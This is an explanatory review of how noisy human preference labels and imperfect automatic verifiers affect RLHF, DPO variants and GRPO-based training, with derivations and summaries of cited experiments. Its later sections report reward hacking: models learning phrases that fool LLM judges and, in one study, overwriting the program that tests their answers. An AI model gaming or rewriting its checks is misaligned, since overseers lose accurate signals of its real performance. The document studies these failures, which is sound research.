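The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns choices into rewards. It assigns each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

P = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d = r(y₁) − r(y₂). Solving for the difference gives d = log(P/(1 − P)). An even split means a difference of 0, and a 90 per cent preference means log 9 = 2.20. Choices determine only differences, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

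Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the policy to earn high rewards. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The sum of the logarithmic terms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference π_ref, and β is its weight. To find the best policy, define

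π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Then r(y) equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the sum gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. It has the Boltzmann form, with β as the temperature, except that the reference policy weights each response.

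### What random flips do to the policy

Suppose people truly prefer one response 90 per cent of the time, and a random 20 per cent of judgements are flipped. The data then show a preference of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. The table shows how often the trained model gives the better response when the reference policy gives both equally often.

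| KL weight β | No flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 89% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Flips slow learning by weakening the average signal, and they also change what training converges to. More data would only make the estimate of 1.05 more precise. With a small β, flips have no visible effect on the trained policy in this example, but the effect is much larger if the reference policy rarely gives the better response. If it gives that response 1 per cent of the time and β = 0.5, training raises the share to 45 per cent without flips and to 8 per cent with them.

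Flips also shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. At a 20 per cent flip rate, a very small difference shrinks to 0.6 of its size, and no difference can exceed log 4 = 1.39. As a result, the flipped data no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If people prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often, the model implies a difference of 4.39 between A and C. After flips, the differences between A and B and between B and C add up to 2.09, but comparing A with C directly gives only 1.34, so the fitted rewards can't match all three comparisons exactly.

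### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same policy without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for r(y) above. The term β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference, leaving

d = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

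where y_w is the recorded winner and y_l the recorded loser. DPO minimises −log(1/(1 + exp(−d))), the usual cross-entropy for the recorded choice, by adjusting the policy directly. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences and the data are plentiful, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so random flips shift both in the same way.

The opposing pulls balance when the model matches the recorded frequencies, as they do for a classifier trained on wrong labels. In the example, DPO therefore stops changing the policy when the policy's implicit rewards, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), correspond to a preference of 74 per cent.

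### When every recorded judgement agrees

If people always prefer one response to another, no finite reward difference can represent that preference. The difference equals log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the response is preferred, and it grows without limit as P approaches one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy then never gives the losing response, however large the weight β on the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent such extreme behaviour.

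Recorded judgements can be unanimous even when the true preference is not. If the true preference for one response is 80 per cent, three judges will all choose it about half the time. With one judgement per pair, which is common, the record is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from unanimous data in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no reward model to regularise, but stopping training early limits the damage.

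When each pair is judged many times, flipped judgements limit how large the difference can be. At a 20 per cent flip rate, even a unanimous preference appears as 80 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of 1.39 (the log-odds of 80 per cent). If each pair is judged only once, a flip reverses the recorded preference. A policy that can fit each pair separately then learns to favour the worse response in that pair, just as image classifiers memorise wrong labels.

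As an alternative, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, which rewards a response for its probability of winning instead of the logarithm of its odds. For two responses that the data contain equally often, IPO's target is a log-odds change of (P − ½)/β from the reference. At β = 1, a unanimous preference gives a change of 0.5, which raises the preferred response's probability from 50 to only 62 per cent. Random flips multiply every P − ½ by the same factor, which is 0.6 at a 20 per cent flip rate. Their effect on IPO is therefore exactly that of a larger β, and correcting for them requires only reducing β.

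### How common are the errors?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected earlier measurements of how often judges' choices disagreed with a more trusted judgement. The range was 19 to 37 per cent for crowd workers and 15 to 41 per cent for AI judges. These figures include honest disagreement about close calls, so they are not flip rates. When Gao and colleagues simulated judges who followed the Bradley–Terry model on a summarisation task, with rewards close to their original scale, about 20 per cent of the choices contradicted the reward ranking.

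They then trained a model with 770 million parameters on judgements with known amounts of noise, scoring it with a larger reward model that they treated as correct. Below 30 per cent noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45 per cent noise but made it worse at 50. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse, which is unsurprising because flipped judgements already keep the policy too close to the reference, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer still.

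### Conservative and robust DPO

Two well-known variants of DPO take an assumed flip rate ε, the same for every pair. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on the recorded choice with weight 1 − ε and on its reverse with weight ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

[(1 − ε) × loss of the recorded choice − ε × loss of its reverse] / (1 − 2ε)

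This is the unbiased correction for wrong labels with equal flip rates in both directions, and they call the method rDPO. With plentiful data, the losses lead to these preferences:

| Loss | True preference 90%, 20% flips | Unanimous preference, no flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 100% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 64% | 80% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 80% | 100% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 90% | 100% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 100% |

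cDPO doesn't undo the flips. It has the same average effect as flipping the data a second time, and its benefit is that it prevents extreme confidence. rDPO recovers the true preference if ε is right, but too high a value is dangerous. In this example, any assumed rate of 26 per cent or more drives the preference to certainty.

The variants also behave differently when a policy starts to memorise individual judgements. DPO's pull on a pair fades as the policy learns to agree with the recorded choice. With ε = 0.2, cDPO's pull reaches zero at 80 per cent agreement and then reverses. rDPO's pull never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 here, so it keeps pulling the policy towards the recorded choice even when that choice is wrong. On average, the correctly labelled pairs outweigh this effect, but only if the policy generalises across pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a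 policy that is linear in fixed features before normalisation, rDPO's error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), much as it does for classifiers trained with the corrected loss.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40 per cent of them flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean data. This order agrees with the formulas, but the test suits rDPO. The clean comparisons followed the reward exactly, and close pairs were removed, so it was correct to push every preference to certainty.

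### Flips that depend on the pair

Corrections that assume one global flip rate did less well in later tests. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance on safety data with up to 30 per cent random flips, but that performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made flips depend on features of the pair, such as response length. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from such features. The table gives the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy's implicit rewards rank correctly, and the win rate is against the model before preference training. ROPO gives suspicious pairs less weight.

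| Method | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 20% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 75.2 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| rDPO | 74.0 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| ROPO | 75.8 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 50.3 |
| FA-DPO | 78.8 | 78.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

When 40 per cent of preferences were flipped, neither global correction was clearly better than plain DPO. The simulation reversed every pair whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8, so judgements were always wrong for some kinds of pair and always right for others, which no single flip rate can describe. The simulation also gave FA-DPO an advantage by generating flips with the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits, although Xu and colleagues supplied FA-DPO with only the length features. Real annotators' errors may not follow any such formula.

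*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each judgement its own reliability weight w, without using features. A weight of 1 means full trust, ½ means the judgement carries no information, and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the policy and lowering the weights of judgements that the policy strongly contradicts. A weight of ½ suits pairs with no real preference, where a forced choice is close to random. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also treats such pairs as a separate case, and observes that most earlier methods treat them less explicitly.

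A single judgement isn't enough to tell reliably whether it is a flip. In the 90 per cent example, 26 of every 100 judgements go against the favourite: 18 flips and 8 genuine minority choices. Reversing all 26 would turn a 90 per cent preference into a unanimous one. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip among n pairs requires reward differences of around log n. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, which corresponds to a preference of 99.99 per cent. Their method also has to start from a broadly correct policy, because reversing every judgement and every weight gives an equally good fit.

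In the language-model test, the method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Correcting for the added flips cannot by itself explain this, because at best it would recover the unflipped labels. The original labels may already have contained errors, or the method may help by limiting overconfidence. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that rDPO, trained with about 27 per cent of labels deliberately flipped at random, likewise did better than DPO trained without the flips. The paper likens this to label smoothing, which softens labels to curb overconfidence.

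### Disagreement is not error

All these corrections assume that each pair of responses has one true preference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other, so a split vote may contain no errors.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response A with probability 0.9, and the other 40 per cent prefer B with the same probability. Overall, they choose A in 58 per cent of comparisons. The figure would be the same if everyone preferred A with probability 0.9 and 40 per cent of judgements were flipped. rDPO with ε = 0.4, trained on the divided population's judgements, would learn the majority's 90 per cent preference for A and remove the minority's view as noise.

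Without a correction, a single reward still combines the groups in a way that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B 70 per cent and C 20 per cent. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B first and predict that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, although 60 per cent do. If C had been left out, A would have come first.

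If the majority falsely claimed to rank C above B, B's score would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. This is an example of the paper's warning that annotators have an incentive to misreport.

A single reward can also serve people poorly on average, because once someone strongly prefers an option, a still stronger preference barely changes how often they choose it. Suppose A is worth 3 to the 60 per cent and nothing to the others, while B is worth 10 to the 40 per cent and nothing to the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 57 per cent of choices favour A, although its average value is 1.8 and B's is 4. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method's distortion as the best attainable average value divided by the average value the method achieves. A policy that always gave A would have a distortion of about 2.2.

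Proposed remedies keep more information about how people's preferences differ. Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible scores for each response, so a response that divides people gets a wide spread instead of a middling score. In experiments with chatbots, this method detected hidden differences in the data and made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training. But someone still has to choose how to use the spread, for example to avoid responses that some people would rate very badly.

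*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) instead seeks one policy for a mixed population. It shows that preference data can consistently define a combination of the groups' rewards only if that combination is a weighted sum, such as the average. Pooled choices are not enough to find that average, because the same 57 per cent choosing A could come from a population in which everyone slightly preferred A.

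Repeated judgements from the same people would help tell the cases apart. In the population split 60 to 40, a person asked twice gives the same answer 82 per cent of the time, while two random people agree 51 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same 58 per cent preference, or if the split came entirely from independent random errors in each judgement, both figures would be 51 per cent.

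## Does an unreliable automatic checker slow learning or change its outcome?

When a program can check the answers to a task, developers often use an automatic verifier instead of human judges. The verifier compares a mathematical answer with an answer key, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2, and a small set of tests can miss a bug. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but they also lower the final accuracy if training stops early or includes a KL penalty. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous because they can lead training to destroy an ability the model already had.

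### Rewards relative to a group

The best-known RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58, so training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

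Since GRPO subtracts the mean, a verifier that accepts many wrong answers can still be useful, provided it accepts correct ones more often.

### How J sets the direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) expresses this observation as an equation. Suppose the verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, regardless of anything else about the answer. Youden's index is J = a − b. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

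If the model answers a question wrongly with probability p, the average reward is

m = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

A correct answer receives an average reward of a, which is J(1 − p) above the mean. A wrong answer receives b, which is Jp below it. The gap between them is J, or J/σ after dividing by the standard deviation σ = √(m(1 − m)). If a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, the average advantages are +0.70 and −0.70, compared with +1 and −1 for a perfect verifier.

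Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a correct one. Multiplying each slope by the average advantage and by how often that kind of answer occurs gives an expected step of −η(J/σ)p(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

change in p per step = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

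Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction in which the share of wrong answers moves. The share falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards one if J is negative, in which case the model unlearns the task. At J = 0 the share has no systematic trend, but chance differences between small groups still make the model drift.

The equation also shows that learning stops if p is exactly 1, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. If there are several ways to answer correctly, the theory predicts that the one the model used most at the start eventually replaces the others, even if the verifier is perfect.

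### What "rate, not fate" assumes

As long as J is positive, the equation has the same end point for a noisy verifier as for a perfect one. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that the verifier's errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

This conclusion assumes that the verifier's errors are random, so that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be accepted and all correct ones are equally likely to be rejected. It also assumes that training takes small steps, follows the expected update, uses fresh answers from the current model and continues indefinitely, with no KL penalty. Finally, the model must give some correct answers at the start.

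J must be positive for each question, because the theory treats every question as a separate problem. If J is 0.9 on easy questions and −0.1 on equally common hard ones, it averages 0.4, but the theory predicts that the model will get worse at the hard ones. J must also stay positive as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites measurements of a verifier that had no answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models producing them became stronger. If such a verifier accepted 90 per cent of correct answers throughout, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The measurements compared different models, so they don't establish that the same decline happens within a training run.

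Even when all the assumptions hold, the delay can be much longer than one would estimate from J alone. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J = 0.5 verifier takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. That estimate holds when the model is right about half the time, but later in training the standard deviation σ also matters. The table applies their equation to two verifiers with J = 0.5, starting from 50 per cent wrong answers, and gives the number of steps for each as a multiple of the number for a perfect verifier.

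| Wrong answers fall to | 25% of verdicts wrong in both directions | All correct and half of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1.4 |

With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the model improves, and dividing by it strengthens the remaining signal. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, σ stays well above zero even when every answer is correct. The share of wrong answers then eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of steps. Training may therefore approach the same outcome too slowly for that outcome to matter.

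### Testing the sign of J

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Python programming. They treated unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random at chosen rates. Training ran for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent.

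| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1, as the theory predicts. The experiment gives much less evidence about the final outcome. Every noisy run ended below the clean one, but two passes through the data were too few to show whether the gap would close, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

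The equation predicts the speeds less well. It implies that the model should change more slowly at J = −0.1 than at J = 0.3, but the model lost nearly all its ability in the time the other runs took to gain two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and got zero reward even when they might have been correct. This would have lowered J further.

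At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did slightly more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this to the long-run rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since rejecting correct answers causes the slow 1/t decline. Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. If every problem had the average success rate of 12.8 per cent, a verifier that only rejected correct answers would give a much smaller σ than one that only accepted wrong ones, and at equal J the model would learn about 2.3 times as fast. This advantage could reverse later in training, so the experiment doesn't show that false acceptances are always worse.

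### A KL penalty changes the end point

With a KL penalty, random errors change the outcome even if training never stops. If training maximises the plain expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), as it does when the reward comes from human preferences. Here r is a for a correct answer and b for a wrong one. The odds of a correct answer are therefore multiplied by

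exp(a/β) / exp(b/β) = exp(J/β)

Suppose the reference model is right half the time and β = 0.2. Training with a perfect verifier raises its accuracy to 99.3 per cent, and training with a verifier with J = 0.4 raises it to 88.1 per cent. More training cannot close this gap, because 88.1 per cent is the optimum for the second verifier.

Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion when they add a KL penalty to their equation. The share of wrong answers settles at a single stable value, which is below the reference model's share if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. This value depends on J, so "rate, not fate" no longer holds. The share approaches 0 or 1 only as the penalty shrinks to zero. When J is negative, a penalty can keep a model from collapsing completely, but it can't make the verifier's signal useful.

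However, their formula for the balance differs from exp(J/β) and includes the learning rate, because they multiply the reward's pull, but not the penalty's, by the learning rate and derive the two pulls from different kinds of gradient. If both pulls came from one objective, the learning rate would cancel.

GRPO's division by σ also weakens the penalty. When the reward and the penalty follow the same gradient, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by exp(J/(βσ)), and because σ is never more than ½, the penalty has at most half its nominal strength. If the checker misjudges 30 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones (J = 0.4), the model in the example settles at 98.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.1 per cent without the division. The final accuracy still depends on J, but the loss can be small if the penalty is weak.

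These effects may account for some large losses under random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, published in 2026, in which random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but lacked clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of an output. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Gupta and Joshi argue that longer training would not necessarily have closed the rest of the gap, because the KL penalty makes the end point depend on J.

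### When errors affect a whole group

A model can learn even when many rewards are wrong, if the errors affect all the answers in a group together. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a chosen share of questions when training models on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 5 to 72 per cent when rewards were reversed for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent when all rewards were correct. At 50 per cent reversed, where J is zero, the model didn't learn.

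For a reversed question, training rewards every wrong answer and penalises every correct one. The model can still improve when 40 per cent of questions are reversed, because what it learns from the other 60 per cent carries over. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when just 30 per cent were reversed. That corresponds to J = 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this kind of error in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per group and no KL penalty. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse all the group's test results together. They scored the models on 90 other problems, using correct test results and averaging two evaluations from late in training.

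The score was 0.890 with clean rewards. Noisy runs scored within 1 point of this at every noise rate tested up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. These figures come from the latest version of the paper, whereas Gupta and Joshi give an earlier threshold of 15 per cent for staying within 2 points. Neither figure is a safe limit, because the 95 per cent confidence interval at 20 per cent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The damage is clear at higher rates, where the best score during training fell from 0.900 with clean rewards to 0.817 at 40 per cent noise and 0.599 at 50 per cent.

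The model scored 0.487 before training, so it improved even at 50 per cent noise, where the test results carry no information on average. The rewards also included a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. The noise did not affect this penalty, so at least some of the gain could have come from better formatting.

Errors that affected single answers did more harm than errors that affected whole groups of answers. At an error rate of 10 per cent, reversing the results for whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, reversing all the test results for individual answers gave 0.863, and reversing individual test results gave 0.852. The last two figures are averages of only two runs each, but a second model showed a similar pattern.

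The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Reversing every reward in a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one. At 20 per cent, it keeps the same sign and 60 per cent of its size.

When all 16 answers are correct, reversing every reward to 0 leaves the advantages at zero and does no harm. If the verifier wrongly rejects just one answer, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the others gets +0.26. The push against the correct answer is strong because the advantage is divided by a small standard deviation. Such pushes partly cancel over many groups, but they add noise on problems where the model has nothing left to learn.

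Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately. Their method cannot compare the two, because swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged when no formatting penalties apply. Gupta and Joshi attribute to this work an earlier recommendation to prioritize precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The latest version of the work therefore gives little support to that recommendation.

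### Which errors do real verifiers make?

The errors of real verifiers are more systematic than random flips. Programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 per cent were correct, usually expressed in a different language, format or notation. Error rates also depend heavily on the checker's configuration. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of the same answers, all mathematically equal to the key.

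Unit tests more often accept wrong answers, because they check only a few cases. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.50.

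If these errors were random, either verifier would be good enough given enough training. In practice, even the milder errors have lowered final accuracy. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, training with a rule-based checker gave an average of 51.8 per cent on mathematics, which rose to 54.5 per cent when a small model corrected the false rejections. In another comparison, training with judges of at most 81 per cent accuracy left the model worse than before, while judges of at least 92 per cent accuracy improved it. Accuracy alone doesn't determine J, but a judge with 81 per cent accuracy would normally have a positive J on a balanced set of answers, so the theory of random errors doesn't easily explain the decline.

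Plesner and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replaced unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge assigned kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and the results don't show which of the smaller judge's errors were responsible.

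### Labels copied from the model's own mistakes

An incorrect answer key does the most damage when it contains a mistake that the model often makes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time, one popular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the verifier rewards that answer and rejects the correct one, so training reinforces the mistake. If the key instead contains a wrong number that the model never produces, the verifier rejects everything. All the advantages are then zero, so the question is wasted, but the model learns nothing false from it.

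If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. J is then −0.5 for this question, and training reinforces the mistake. The effect of a bad label therefore depends heavily on whether the model would have given the answer it contains anyway.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the harmful case in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using the model's own wrong answers as labels. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were of this kind, and by 9.8 points when all were. Models trained this way could also do worse than the untrained model when allowed several attempts at each problem, a sign that training had narrowed the range of answers they tried.

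About 16 per cent of the experiment's supposedly wrong labels were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had marked an equivalent answer wrong. "All labels wrong" therefore overstates the actual error rate.

This result is compatible with those of Lv and Plesner. The errors they studied reversed rewards at random, while those Zhu and Kang studied followed the model's tendencies. Errors of the second kind are a realistic concern because language models are often used to write answer keys and tests. A model in training that shares the misconceptions of the model that wrote the key would be especially likely to give the answers the key wrongly accepts.

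### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A J close to 1 at the start of training may give no protection against a systematic error. Suppose a verifier always accepts outputs that contain a certain word and marks all others correctly. At first, 1 per cent of the model's outputs contain the word, and all of these are wrong. Of the other outputs, 60 per cent are correct. The table shows what happens if the word spreads and the model's accuracy on the other outputs stays the same.

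| Outputs with the word | Average reward | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 59% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 48% | 38% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 30% | 71% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 6% | 96% | 0.04 |

The reward rises as accuracy falls, and J is positive throughout. Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't apply because the verifier no longer treats all wrong answers alike. An output with the word always receives a reward of 1, while an attempt at the problem receives 0.6 on average. Learning to use one word in every output is also much easier than learning to solve the remaining 40 per cent of problems.

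When a verifier accepts wrong answers that contain a particular word, the effect on learning depends on how often the model produces that trigger by chance and how much reward it gains by doing so. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both factors in controlled arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. As Gupta and Joshi recount, random errors mostly delayed learning, although one model ended with lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for training without verifier errors. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent.

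A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. A model that solves more than half of the problems would lose reward by relying on it. Across the experiments, the loss of accuracy followed the product of the trigger's initial frequency and the extra reward it brought. The same trigger may therefore do little damage in a model that rarely uses it and a great deal in one that uses it more often.

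Systematically rejecting correct answers is usually less harmful, because it withholds reward from good answers without rewarding bad ones. Models often found a way around it. One switched to Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English. But when the checker rejected correct answers across a whole type of problem, the models had no way around it, and learning stalled on those problems.

Similar failures have occurred with verifiers that nobody had sabotaged. Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found language-model judges that would accept a phrase such as "Thought Process:" in place of a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that in a training run with such a judge, 94 per cent of the outputs ended up consisting of that phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to produce empty outputs. Since the other five did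 not collapse, chance seems to play a part in whether a model finds the weakness.

Other false acceptances were harmless because the model had no reliable way to produce them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. The weakness did not spread during 800 steps of training. A bug that one set of tests misses may be of no use on the next problem, unlike a phrase that the checker accepts on every problem.

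A more capable model can make the problem worse by finding triggers that a weaker one would miss. Some verifiers also run in an environment that the model can change. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a model could overwrite the program that tested its answers, only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Six models were first trained on example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained the trick. Two of these six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

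Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate, which reconciles most of the conflicting results. Their review compares only the direction of changes because the experiments differ too much to pool. It also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Why random rewards improved some models

The reliance on Qwen matters because some of its models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Since J = 0 for random rewards, the theory predicts no systematic gain. Other model families, including Llama, improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a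 newer mathematics competition.

One explanation is that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as computer code, which seems to help it solve problems. Clipping could have reinforced this habit. With a typical clipping limit of 20 per cent, training stops lowering a word's probability once it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.72. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops training from raising it. For a word with probability 0.01, the limits are 0.008 and 0.012, and both can take effect. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the downward pushes on common words, so common habits become stronger. Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't include this effect because they assume steps too small for clipping to matter.

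A second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers without improving its reasoning.

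*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the first explanation, arguing that clipping has too small an effect to guide learning. It also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the models' general strength. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

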